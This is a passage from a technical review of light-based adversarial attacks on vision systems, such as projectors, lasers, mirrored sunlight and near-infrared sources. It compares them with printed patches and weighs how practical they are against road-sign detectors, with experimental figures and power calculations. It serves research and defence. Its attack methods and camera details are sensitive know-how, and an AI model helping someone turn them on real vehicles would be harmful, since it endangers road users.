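# Light-based attacks on cameras: how practical they are outside the laboratory, and how they compare with printed patches

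## What is a physical adversarial attack, and when is one practical?

A physical adversarial attack is a change to a scene, its lighting or a camera's view, made to cause a chosen error in a recognition system. A recognition system is software, today nearly always a deep neural network, that turns camera images into labels such as "stop sign" or "person". Cars use such systems to find signs, lanes and other road users, and surveillance cameras use them to find people. In a light-based attack, the attacker shines a projector, lamp or laser onto an object or directly into the lens. More research has gone into patches, which are printed patterns that the attacker sticks on an object or places in the scene. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists 46 main methods, including 22 that use stickers or patches and five that use light.

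The idea of an adversarial example comes from work on digital images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define it as an image that a system labels wrongly, made by altering a correctly labelled image in a way that a person cannot see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, drop the condition that the change be invisible and count any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. This wider definition suits the physical world better because, as Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems*, cameras lose very small changes, so most physical attacks are large enough for people to notice. They keep a weaker condition, that a person must still identify the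 object correctly, which can allow a pattern of coloured light on a stop sign but rules out covering the sign with a sack.

### From the scene to the driving decision

Sunlight or lamplight falls on a sign, the sign reflects part of it, and the lens focuses that part on the sensor. How bright the sign comes out also depends on the exposure, which is the amount of light the sensor collects for one image. The camera controls exposure mainly through the time for which the sensor gathers light, and it shortens that time when the scene is bright. For a matt surface the result is roughly

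recorded brightness ≈ k × r × (A + L)

where k stands for the exposure and r for the share of light that the surface reflects. A is the illuminance from the sun or from lamps (the amount of visible light falling on a surface, per unit area, measured in lux), and L is the illuminance that the attacker adds.

A patch changes r. Because A multiplies every part of the sign equally, the patch keeps its contrast with the rest of the sign in dull or bright light. A projected pattern changes L, so its contrast depends on the ratio of L to A. A pattern that adds 1,000 lux triples the brightness of a surface in a hall lit at 500 lux, but adds only 5 per cent to a sign that receives 20,000 lux outdoors. Changing the exposure cannot restore the contrast, because k multiplies the sun's light and the attacker's light equally. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for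 Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) notes another disadvantage compared with patches. Because L cannot fall below zero, a projector can brighten a surface within limits but cannot darken it, and the object's own colour always shows through.

Light aimed straight into the lens largely avoids this limit because it doesn't have to reflect off anything first. A strong source can turn part of the image pure white, or make the camera shorten its exposure until the rest of the scene goes dark. Many sensors also have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image row by row, so a flickering light can leave stripes across the image. However, the attacker has to hit a small lens, which is usually moving if the camera is on a vehicle.

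An image processor next turns the sensor's raw values into a picture by reconstructing colours, reducing noise, adjusting brightness and often compressing the result. Some cameras also use HDR fusion, which merges short and long exposures to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. These steps can degrade a fine pattern. Kurakin and colleagues tested a similar effect by applying single transformations to digital adversarial images. Changes of brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5 per cent of the images from their two simpler methods, while blur, noise and compression could undo 80 to 90 per cent of those from the methods that work in many small steps.

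The picture then goes to the recognition model. A classifier gives one label to the whole image, while a detector proposes boxes around possible objects and gives each box a confidence and a set of class probabilities. The system reports only the boxes that clear a threshold. Tracking software links the detections from one frame to the next, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module steers and brakes. According to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an early error can lead to a wrong trajectory or sudden braking.

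An error in the model's output for a single frame can also disappear before it affects the rest of the system. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports tests in which object tracking made attacks harder but did not stop carefully designed ones. A single-frame error is therefore weaker evidence than system-level success, where the attack changes what the whole product shows or does.

Patches and light both act at the start of this chain. Wei and colleagues distinguish attacks that change the object, the space between object and camera, or the camera itself. Most patches sit on the object, though *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with a dot pattern that goes on the lens. The attacker needs access to the camera but doesn't have to touch the object. Light appeals to attackers mainly because it can reach the object or the lens from a distance.

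### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Most attacks on detectors aim to cause one of two errors. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) gave them their current names in *Seeing isn't Believing*. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, while an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. A hiding attack only has to push either the box confidence or the probability of the correct class below the threshold, but an appearing attack has to raise both the box confidence and a class probability. An attacker may also want the system to misread an object, for example to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Producing one particular wrong label is harder than producing any wrong label.

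The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, and can calculate how each small change to the image would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge. The attacker can query the target repeatedly and keep whatever works, or use black-box transfer, which means designing the attack on a substitute model and then using it on the target, hoping that both make the same mistakes.

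Most of the early physical work was white-box. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) defended this choice in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle's model and that designers of defences need to know what a strong attacker can do. The second reason is a good one for research on defences, but it does not show that a stranger at the roadside could carry out a white-box attack.

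### The dispute of 2017

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to ask whether adversarial examples for neural networks still work when photographed. They altered images to fool a standard classifier, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the cropped photographs through the same classifier. With their simplest method at its strongest setting, the classifier labelled 36.4 per cent of the altered photographs correctly, against 79.8 per cent of the clean ones. Photographing undid only 12.5 per cent of the alterations that had originally fooled the classifier, but 72.2 per cent with a subtler method. The test was mild, because the phone pointed more or less straight at the page in normal indoor light. Their only evidence of black-box transfer was a demonstration in which several of the prints also fooled a phone app built on a different model.

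Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera moves. They printed altered stop signs and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, a detector found signs altered by one method 45 per cent as often as unaltered prints; at a metre and a half, it was 96 per cent as often. They also fixed prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. In one case, the detector labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and was right in all the others. They argued that a car taking a running majority vote over its frames would ignore such errors.

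The experiment was less decisive than the paper's title suggests. At the longer distance the detector found only 28 per cent of the unaltered prints, so there were few detections for an attack to prevent. One pattern, made against a classifier, worked better from further away. None of the patterns was designed to work over a range of distances. The authors recognised this and asked whether anyone could build an example that works under most viewing conditions.

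An answer came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, a method that has shaped much of the later work on patches and on light. The attacker no longer looks for a pattern that fools the model in one image, but for one that fools it on average over many simulated views:

maximise, over x′: E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

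Here x is the original object or image, x′ the altered one and y* the wrong label that the attacker wants. Each t is a random transformation, such as a change in angle, distance, brightness or camera noise, and E is the average over all of them. The first term favours patterns that produce the wrong label in many views. The second penalises visible difference (d), and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In practice, a computer draws a batch of random views, calculates how the pattern should change for each, averages the results, adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats with new views. The calculation requires access to the model's inner workings, so the basic method is white-box.

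Athalye and colleagues used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and was right twice. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. They also found that an attack meant to work across a wider range of views generally needs a larger, more visible alteration.

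Eykholt and colleagues applied the same idea to road signs. They added real photographs of signs to the simulated views, because simulation may miss physical effects, and shaped the resulting pattern as stickers that resemble graffiti. In 84.8 per cent of frames filmed from a moving car, a classifier labelled a stop sign with these stickers as the wrong sign they had chosen. However, they had built the classifier themselves, and it worked on images cropped to the sign. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and his co-authors ran two ordinary detectors on the same pictures and videos, and both found the stickered signs about as well as normal ones. They argued that a detector has to place its own box around the sign, and that the box's position always varies slightly, which disturbs the pattern.

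By December three of the four, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had fooled a detector themselves. In their paper *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), only the most heavily altered of three printed signs worked at all well as a physical object, and they acknowledged that its poor contrast with a tree behind it might have helped. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the sticker method to detectors. Zhao and colleagues then reported outdoor success rates above 60 per cent on one detector and above 78 per cent on another, at distances of 1 to 25 metres and angles up to 60 degrees to either side. So motion does not defeat these attacks in principle. The requirement that an attack succeed in most frames has held up much better, and Zhao and colleagues adopted it.

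Simulated views are harder to get right for light than for print. Kusakabe and colleagues used simulation to design a projected pattern that would make a locker vanish from a depth-estimation model's output, but the pattern lost much of its effect in the real scene. They attribute this to differences in reflectance, ambient light and camera noise. They then tested every candidate pattern with a real projector and camera instead of the simulator. This worked on an indoor one-twelfth-scale model after about 25,000 trial projections. The method counts as black-box because it needs no access to the model's parameters, but it does need the model's full output after every trial, which few people standing near a road could obtain.

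### Five tests of practicality

Wei and colleagues say a physical attack should be effective, hard for people to notice, and robust to changing conditions. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to spell out what a real attacker wants and can do. They add that an attack may not capture the real security problem if the attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal, and that anyone who only wants cars to miss a stop sign could cover it up. Combined and applied to cameras, these requirements give five tests.

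1. The attack works without inside knowledge of the target. Transfer to an unknown model passes, and transfer to a product on sale is better evidence still. A black-box method that needs thousands of queries passes only if the attacker could really make them.

2. It works in the light of the place. For a road that means daylight as well as night. A result from a dim laboratory says little about noon unless the authors give the illuminance, so that a reader can compare the attacker's light with the sun's.

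3. It lasts through a moving approach. The usual measure is the per-frame success rate, the share of video frames in which the model makes the intended error. Where the failures fall matters as well. Zhao and colleagues put the braking distance at 60 km/h on a dry road at 20 metres, so a hiding attack that starts to work only ten metres from the sign leaves the detector all the frames that count.

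4. It changes what the system does. The car fails to brake, or brakes for nothing, or shows the wrong speed limit to the driver. Fewer studies get this far, and Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing among the main gaps in the field.

5. Somebody can carry it out unnoticed, with equipment that they can obtain. This covers the pattern, the device and the person operating it. Fang and colleagues argue that people easily overlook light-based attacks because they resemble natural effects of light. That cannot hold for all of them, since Kusakabe and colleagues call their own projected patterns substantial and perceptible. Print has the same trouble: *ShapeShifter* (2018), which fooled a detector with printed stop signs, concedes that a person would probably notice the changes. How much this matters depends on who is looking. A pedestrian may take an odd glow on a sign for a reflection,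 and a car with no driver has nobody on board to wonder about it.

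## Can a visible pattern of light on a sign fool a camera in daylight?

Researchers have fooled recognition models outdoors with a projector, but the experiment with the most detailed light measurements took place shortly before sunset. Indoors, the same attack had largely stopped working at 600 lux, and a sign in open daylight receives many times that. The colour of the surface and the strength of the light already falling on it limit what a projector can do.

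### The colours a projector can produce

A camera records red, green and blue separately, and projected light adds to each. Suppose the paint on a stop sign reflects 50 per cent of red light and 5 per cent of blue. Projecting blue light as strong as the blue in the ambient light doubles the sign's blue reading from 5 units to 10, but the red reading stays at 50, so the sign still looks red. The same light leaves an obvious blue tint on the white lettering. Most projections on a stop sign come out reddish, as Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) note in *SLAP*, whereas a sticker can be black or white anywhere on the sign.

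Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, express the relation as a formula for each pixel:

g = V · M(f) + b

Here f is the colour the computer sends to the projector, and g is the colour the camera records. M describes the projector's distortion, since doubling the input does not double the light. V is a three-by-three matrix that converts projected colour into recorded colour, and it varies from point to point with the surface. The last term, b, is what the camera records from the background light alone. The projector can only run between zero and full power, so g is limited to a range of colours, the darkest of which is b.

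Added light cannot darken an object, but the OPAD attack partly gets around this limit. It floods the object with even grey light, then weakens that light in some places and strengthens it in others. This can make parts of the object darker than they were under the grey light, but never darker than they are under the background light alone.

How well this works depends on the object. Projected light works well on fabric and rough surfaces, but a bright red shirt is difficult because its red reading is already too strong, and an apple is difficult because it is shiny. Gnanasambandam and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker cannot make the pattern unnoticeable, because it must be strong enough to survive losses in the projector and at the surface. In an outdoor proof of concept, they used a projector rated at 3,600 lumens to make a classifier read a real metal stop sign as a speed limit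 of 30. (Lumens measure a lamp's total output, and one lumen spread over one square metre gives one lux.) They tested only one sign in one setting, so the result does not show how success changes with light or distance.

Lovisotto and colleagues call their attack SLAP, for short-lived adversarial perturbations, because the attacker can switch it on for one car and off for the next. They project 27 plain colours onto the sign one after another, film the results in less than two minutes, and note the surface colour and projected colour that produced each recorded colour. A small neural network then learns to predict the recorded colour from the other two. The recorded colours already reflect the effects of ambient light, exposure and paint, so the researchers don't have to model the optics or measure these factors separately.

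The network also makes it possible to design the pattern by calculation. For any small change in the projected image, it gives the resulting change in the camera's picture, and the recognition model gives the resulting change in its score for "stop sign". A computer can therefore work backwards from the score to a better projection. Slightly simplified, it solves

minimise, over w: E[J(f(t + P(x, w)))] + λ · ‖P(x, w) − x‖ + TV(w)

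where x is the sign, w the projected image and P(x, w) the predicted appearance of the sign under that projection. The letter t stands for a road background, f for the recognition model (not the projector input of the earlier formula) and J for the score that the attacker wants to push down. E averages over many backgrounds, sign sizes, angles and brightness levels. The term with λ penalises visible change, and TV penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring areas, which a camera would blur. This is expectation over transformation, the white-box method of Athalye and colleagues, with a model of the projector built in.

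The simulated brightness changes are small, at most 13 steps up or down on a scale of 255, so each pattern suits a fairly narrow range of ambient light. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare a set of patterns in advance and switch between them as the light changes.

### How SLAP performed as the light increased

For the main experiment, the team placed an office projector two metres from a real stop sign, 60 cm across, in a lecture theatre. The projector added about 800 lux of white light to the sign. Ceiling lights and a floodlight set the ambient light to five levels from 120 to 600 lux, and the team designed new patterns for each level. They then filmed the sign with a phone. They had made the colour measurements with a webcam, so the attack did not depend on knowing the exact camera in advance.

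Of the target models, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN are general detectors, while Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN are sign classifiers from the sticker experiments of Eykholt and colleagues. The table gives the share of frames in which each model missed the sign under a pattern designed for that model. Each share is based on about 3,400 to 7,900 frames. The second column is 800 lux divided by the ambient light.

| Ambient light (lux) | Projector light ÷ ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
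|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 6.7 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 180 | 4.4 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 85.7% | 100.0% |
| 300 | 2.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 440 | 1.8 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 43.7% | 97.4% |
| 600 | 1.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The attack fails at very different light levels depending on the model. It stops working on Mask R-CNN between 180 and 300 lux, when the projector's light is still almost three times as strong as the room's. Lovisotto and colleagues found that Mask R-CNN sometimes recognises a stop sign from faint reflections in windows, or from the octagonal outline alone. Light on the face of a sign leaves that outline intact. However, Mask R-CNN takes about 300 milliseconds per frame, against 22 for YOLOv3, which is a disadvantage in a moving car.

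The figures for the two classifiers deserve less weight. The researchers marked the sign by hand and used software to track it, so neither model had to find the sign first. Lisa-CNN also missed a few signs when there was no attack, and the success rate counts every miss. A table from the tests of defences gives higher rates for both classifiers (for example, 12.8 per cent instead of 7.2 for Gtsrb-CNN at 600 lux), but shows the same downward trend.

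In brighter light, Gtsrb-CNN also missed the sign under patterns designed for other models. At 440 lux it missed the sign in 43.7 per cent of frames under its own pattern, and in 40.3 and 41.1 per cent under the patterns designed for the two detectors. At 600 lux the pattern made for YOLOv3 fooled it in 32.5 per cent of frames, more than four times as often as its own did. At 300 lux the detectors' patterns had almost no effect on it. Something other than the careful design of the pattern must be causing many of the misses in brighter light, perhaps the floodlight or the way the videos were shot. The table therefore probably overstates what the attack itself achieved against Gtsrb-CNN at 440 lux.

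The videos covered distances of 1 to 12 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees to either side. At 120 lux the patterns worked across this whole range, except that they worked less well against Mask R-CNN at short distances, where a car may no longer have room to brake.

The outdoor test was on a private road in early October. As before, the ambient light on the sign was about 120 lux and the projector stood about two metres in front of it. A car approached at 10 to 15 km/h with its headlights on and a phone filming from inside. Between 18 metres and about 7 metres, where the sign left the picture, the classifiers missed it in every frame and the detectors in more than 77 per cent. The team had reused the patterns from the lecture theatre without taking new measurements, which is good evidence that the method still works in a different place. They also tested at 190, 280 and 450 lux, but even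 the brightest of these is closer to a well-lit room than to daytime on a road. The phone only recorded video, so the test did not show whether a car's automated system would brake.

In dim light, patterns designed for one model also fooled some others. At 120 lux, patterns designed for Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7 per cent of frames and from Gtsrb-CNN in none. Patterns designed for either detector also hid it from Google's commercial image recognition service in every frame tested, but those rates fell to 72 and 66 per cent at 300 lux and to 24 and 17 per cent at 600 lux. The tests on Google's service used one frame per second and only frames from within six metres, because the service missed most signs further away even without an attack. Some of the misses at 600 lux may therefore be ordinary errors. At that light level, the pattern designed for Mask R-CNN had almost no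 effect on Mask R-CNN itself, yet Google's service missed the sign in 17 per cent of frames.

### What daylight would require

Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that the attack is suitable during the day only in dark overcast weather or around sunrise and sunset, when the ambient light is below 400 lux. They put a sunny day at about 18,000 lux. A rough calculation, which comes from none of the studies, shows how large the gap is for a sign that receives 25,000 lux.

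- SLAP's 800 lux would brighten it by 800 ÷ 25,000, or about 3 per cent.
- To keep the ratio of the weakest case in the table, 800 to 600, the projector would have to add 25,000 × 800 ÷ 600, or about 33,000 lux.
- A square 60 cm on each side has an area of 0.36 square metres, so about 12,000 lumens would have to land on the sign.

The larger of two long-range projectors that Lovisotto and colleagues consider cost $44,379 and emits 12,000 lumens, all of which would have to hit the sign for a daylight attack to work. In their own experiment, the projector emitted about 2,200 lumens, but only 288 (800 × 0.36), or 13 per cent, fell on the square around the sign. At that share, a daylight attack would need a projector of more than 90,000 lumens.

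Even this calculation understates the light needed for a reliable attack, because at a ratio of 800 to 600 three of the four models still recognised the sign in more than 80 per cent of frames. Matching the ratio at 120 lux, where the attack was reliable, would take about 167,000 lux, or 60,000 lumens on the sign. In dull weather the light needed falls in proportion to the daylight. If the sign receives 5,000 lux, the 800 to 600 ratio would need 2,400 lumens on the sign and the reliable ratio 12,000.

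Distance makes the attack harder because the beam spreads. Lovisotto and colleagues calculate that, in ambient light of 120 lux, a $3,200 projector could deliver their 800 lux from 7.5 metres and the $44,379 one from 13 metres. Neither the price nor the distance rules out an attack at dusk, but a projector bright enough for SLAP to work at noon would be hard to obtain and even harder to conceal.

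### Lasers, shadows and borrowed sunlight

A laser concentrates its light on a small area. One lumen on a square centimetre gives 10,000 lux, so a laser spot can stand out in conditions that would wash out a projected picture. But the attacker has less control over the pattern, and can choose only the position, size and colour of a spot or streak.

Published papers disagree on how well this works by day. In *Adversarial Laser Spot*, Hu (2022) tunes the physical properties of laser spots with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and recombines them. Hu claims this is the first light-based physical attack to work in the daytime. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) wrote in *RFLA* that existing optical attacks, including an earlier laser-beam attack called AdvLB, work only in the dark. "Daytime" is too vague to settle the disagreement without a light level in lux. Gnanasambandam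 and colleagues raise a separate objection to laser beams: the attacker can make the model wrong but cannot choose the wrong answer, and the disturbance has practically no upper limit. The lack of a limit matters because a strong enough light will spoil any picture.

An attacker can also cast a shadow on a sign by holding an object between it and the sun. This removes light, which a projector cannot do, and the contrast survives in bright weather because the shadow deepens as the sun gets stronger. However, Wang and colleagues describe the existing shadow attack as limited to a triangle in a single colour such as grey.

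Their own attack, RFLA, uses a mirror to throw sunlight onto the object. A coloured transparent sheet tints the light, and a paper cut-out gives it a shape, such as a triangle or hexagon. An optimiser searches for the position, size, shape and colour that most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. The search is black-box, but it needs the model's output for every trial. The researchers found that the reflected colour differs from the colour of the sheet, so they measured the reflected colours and let the search choose only from those.

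Wang and colleagues say that using the sun solves the problem of bright surroundings, and they have a point about brightness. Direct sun can exceed 80,000 lux, and a plain mirror reflects most of it, which is more than the 33,000 lux in the calculation above. If a mirror and a coloured sheet together deliver 30 per cent of the sunlight, the sign gains 24,000 lux. That nearly doubles the brightness of a sign that already receives 25,000 lux and quadruples that of a shaded sign at 8,000 lux. The attacker's light also brightens and dims with the sun, so a brighter day does not make the pattern harder to see.

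But the method needs a clear sky and a spot where the mirror can face both the sun and the sign. The sun moves by up to a quarter of a degree per minute, which shifts a reflection ten metres away by about 4 cm. Because the sun is a disc half a degree wide, the edge of a shape cut out at the mirror blurs over about 9 cm at that distance. A plain triangle might still be recognisable on a 60 cm sign, but fine detail would be lost. The attacker would have to stand close and keep adjusting the mirror. Shadows drift and blur in the same way.

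The evidence is also weaker than RFLA's success rate of over 99 per cent suggests, because that figure comes from shapes drawn on digital images, with up to 70 per cent opacity. A shape drawn this way replaces part of the original colour, so a dark green triangle makes a white surface darker, which reflected light can't do. Wang and colleagues also ran physical tests, with sunlight by day and a flashlight when there was no sun, but only the sunlight tests are evidence of how well the attack works in daylight. They targeted classifiers, not detectors.

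Other researchers have tried patterns that resemble ordinary patches of light, such as sun falling through leaves, because a passer-by would not find them suspicious. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a digital comparison on 300 photographs that included one such attack, first developed for traffic signs. It was very weak, lowering the accuracy of four image recognition models by 0 to 3 percentage points, while a shadow attack lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Neither attack was designed for these models, so the comparison may understate both, but it does not support the idea that natural-looking light is a strong attack in general.

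### Changing viewpoints and newer models

Most projector attacks assume a camera in one fixed position. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) tried to remove that assumption. They photographed an object from 18 positions under several projected patterns and built a three-dimensional computer model of how it looks under projected light. They then searched for one pattern that works from all 18 positions, and tested it by projecting it onto the real object and photographing it from 20 new positions.

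Across five static scenes, with objects such as an envelope and a jersey, the pattern caused a wrong label of any kind in 74.9 per cent of cases and a chosen wrong label in 32.0 per cent. Two earlier methods that plan for a single viewpoint reached 58.3 and 56.9 per cent for any wrong label, and 7.2 and 18.8 per cent for a chosen one. In a further test on three other scenes, planning for 18 viewpoints instead of one raised the rate for any wrong label from 50.7 to 90.9 per cent. The rate also depends heavily on the scene, since the same method reached 74.9 per cent on the first five scenes and 90.9 per cent on these three.

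The name stands for "view-invariant", which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. In the one scene for which Han and colleagues list all the camera positions, the distances run from 63 to 75 cm. The angles vary widely, up to 57 degrees to one side, but the object stays almost the same size in the picture. When a car drives towards a sign, the main change is in the sign's size. Han and colleagues also describe the method as independent of the classifier because a single pattern fools three classifiers. However, they used those same three to design the pattern, so the result does not show that it would fool an unknown model.

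The object has to stay still from the first photograph to the final projection, and a slight movement can mean starting again. A road sign meets that condition better than a person or a vehicle. Preparation takes about 15 minutes of training and another 30 to 45 minutes of optimisation for each scene. An attacker could do this in advance, but would first need to spend some time in front of the object with a projector and a camera. Dark surfaces are harder to attack because they absorb the projected light.

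Kusakabe and colleagues' attack needs even more time at the scene, because it tests every candidate pattern with a real projector and camera. Besides the older depth-estimation model described earlier, they attacked a recent one, Depth Anything V2. At the stated settings, the search could take up to about 54,000 projections, roughly twice as many as for the older model. They measured how much of the target, a model locker, remained in the depth estimate, on a scale from 1 (fully present) to 0 (completely gone), and the attack reduced it to 0.31. The camera and the scale model stayed fixed, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the attack would work on roads, but it suggests that newer depth models are still vulnerable.

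Zhao, Hu and colleagues used one coloured triangle of light to attack vision-language models, which link pictures with text and can describe a scene or answer questions about it. In digital tests on 300 photographs, the triangle cut the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP, a widely used recognition model, from 93 to 11 per cent, and that of LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about images, from 68 to 24 per cent. As with RFLA, the digital triangle is a half-transparent overlay that can darken as well as brighten the image, so real light may not be able to reproduce it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results may not carry over to current ones.

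For the physical tests, the researchers shone a flashlight through a coloured sheet and a cut-out onto everyday objects and filmed five- to seven-second clips with phones on tripods. The attack worked in some clips. One model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and another described a backpack as a vase. The researchers picked these captions from frames where the models had made mistakes, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

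The models' order of vulnerability also changed between the two settings. In the digital tests, OpenAI's CLIP lost the most accuracy of the four recognition models and EVA-CLIP the least. Under the real flashlight, EVA-CLIP was among the easier ones to fool and OpenAI's CLIP among the harder. Because the digital tests did not predict which model was most vulnerable, their success rates are a poor guide to how well a real lamp would work in the same scene, and even less reliable for outdoor use at noon.

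## Does infrared light make the attack easier to hide and to deploy?

People cannot see a pattern made with near-infrared light, which removes one of the projector's main weaknesses. Near-infrared attacks have also worked on signs at about 1,000 lux, well above the levels at which the SLAP projector attack was reliable. But they work only on cameras that let near-infrared through, and in every test with a moving car the light source was either on the sign or within three metres of it.

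### Why a camera registers light that people cannot see

Human vision fades out at the deep red end of the spectrum, between about 700 and 780 nanometres (billionths of a metre), but the silicon in nearly all camera sensors responds to light up to about 1,100 nanometres. Silicon detects light when a photon has enough energy to free an electron, and near-infrared photons have enough. A pixel collects the freed electrons but does not record which wavelength freed them, so the camera gets its colours from red, green and blue filters over the pixels. These filters also let some near-infrared through. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues explain in *Invisible Reflections* (2024) that this light appears in the picture as a false colour, usually purple or magenta and sometimes orange.

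Most ordinary cameras have a filter in front of the whole sensor that passes visible light and blocks near-infrared. Without it, colours come out wrong. Leaves, for example, reflect a lot of near-infrared and can look pinkish. But the filter also removes light that would help the camera at night.

The attack's success depends heavily on this filter. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed an infrared pattern in front of a sign and filmed it using the same type of sensor with and without the filter. Two classifiers misread the sign in every image taken without the filter. When the filter was in place, they read every image correctly, with an average confidence of about 93 per cent.

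It is harder to establish which vehicles lack the filter, because manufacturers seldom say. Sato and colleagues name the Tesla Model 3, relying on an earlier study, *I Can See the Light* (2021). In their conference slides, they say they also confirmed this for a car on sale, which they do not name. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) say that most modern vehicles often have no such filter. They mention sensing systems from Mobileye and Mercedes, but for Tesla they cite the same 2021 study, and they do not count models. However, for one of the two automotive cameras in their tests, Sato and colleagues used a unit with its filter removed, which suggests that some automotive cameras do come with one.

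Many surveillance cameras keep an infrared filter in place by day and move it aside after dark, so an infrared attack on them would work only at night. The claim in *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) that most cameras have no infrared filter because they have to work in low light is therefore too broad.

### Four set-ups

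*I Can See the Light* used infrared to create false objects in a vehicle camera's picture. According to Sato and colleagues, at 12 metres it needed a 30-watt LED source pointed straight at the camera. An earlier attack on face recognition, *Invisible Mask* (2018), hid infrared lights in a hat but worked only at short distances. The four more recent designs in the table don't need to aim at a moving lens. Two light up a sign from nearby, one puts the lights on the sign itself, and one puts them on the moving object the attacker wants to hide.

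| Study | Light source | Where it is | Ambient light | Camera | What the attacker needs from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Laser, 45 to 226 milliwatts outdoors | 1.5 to 3 m from the sign in the driving tests | 120 lux at night, 982 by day | Four models, two of them automotive | Confidence scores |
| Zimmer and colleagues | 12-watt lamp behind a printed film | 2 m from the sign | About 1,000 lux | Two camera modules | Class probabilities, or transfer from another model |
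| Kühr and colleagues | Low-power LEDs on spinning blades | On the sign or just in front of it | Indoors by day; at night with car headlights | One camera module | Output labels |
| You and colleagues | Nine small lights | On the moving object | Adjustable lamps in a dark box, no lux values | One camera, 30 frames per second | Full output after each trial |

All four attacks are black-box, but the attacker still needs the outputs of the target model or a similar model, and must know that the camera has no filter.

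### Lighting the sign from nearby

Sato and colleagues shine a circle of laser light on the sign. Because the surface is slightly rough, the reflected waves interfere with each other and the camera records a grainy patch of bright and dark spots, known as speckle. The attacker chooses only the circle's horizontal and vertical position, its diameter and the laser's power.

To choose the laser patch's position, size and power, the researchers photographed a sign with and without the laser at several powers and sizes, then subtracted one picture from the other to isolate the laser's light. A neural network predicted how the patch would look at combinations they had not photographed. A computer then pasted these patches onto pictures of the sign and searched for the combination that most reduced the model's confidence in the right label, averaged over simulated changes in brightness, angle and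 noise. Indoors at 100 lux, the chosen patches fooled every model in every trial. A laser aimed at random parts of a stop sign never fooled three of the four models and fooled the fourth in 20 per cent of trials, so the choice of position and size matters for stop signs.

In the outdoor tests, a car approached the sign from 12 metres away at 5, 8 and 13 km/h. The classifiers, which received images already cropped to the sign, misread it in 85 to 100 per cent of frames at night and 80 to 100 per cent by day. The general detector YOLOv3 was harder to fool. In an indoor test, a patch designed for a camera six metres away hid a stop sign at that distance but not at four, five or seven metres.

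Sato and colleagues claim that the attack has a range of 25 metres with only 26 milliwatts. That figure comes from a separate test on a speed limit sign. They do not give the light level for that test, although they claim elsewhere in the paper that the range holds by day and by night. In the daytime test that they describe in detail, the laser stood 1.5 metres from the sign and needed up to 226 milliwatts. They shortened the distance to reach the required power and pattern size within their safety limits.

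The attack also depends on the car's position. At distances of three to six metres, one stop-sign attack always worked with the camera 1 metre to the side, but never worked with it 1.5 metres to the side. Since signs stand beside the road, a camera in the middle of a lane could easily be that far to the side. Patches designed on one type of classifier fooled three others every time on a speed limit sign, but failed in five of six combinations on a stop sign. The researchers attribute these failures to the low contrast between the speckle and red paint.

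Zimmer and colleagues replace the laser with a lamp and a transparent film carrying small printed squares. The squares block the infrared, so the camera sees blocks of the sign's normal colour on a tinted background. For each colour channel they model the tinted area as

value with infrared = normal value + ρ × normal red value

where ρ measures the strength of the tint and shrinks as the ambient light gets stronger. The search begins with randomly placed squares, moves some of them and keeps a change only if it brings the model's output closer to the attacker's goal.

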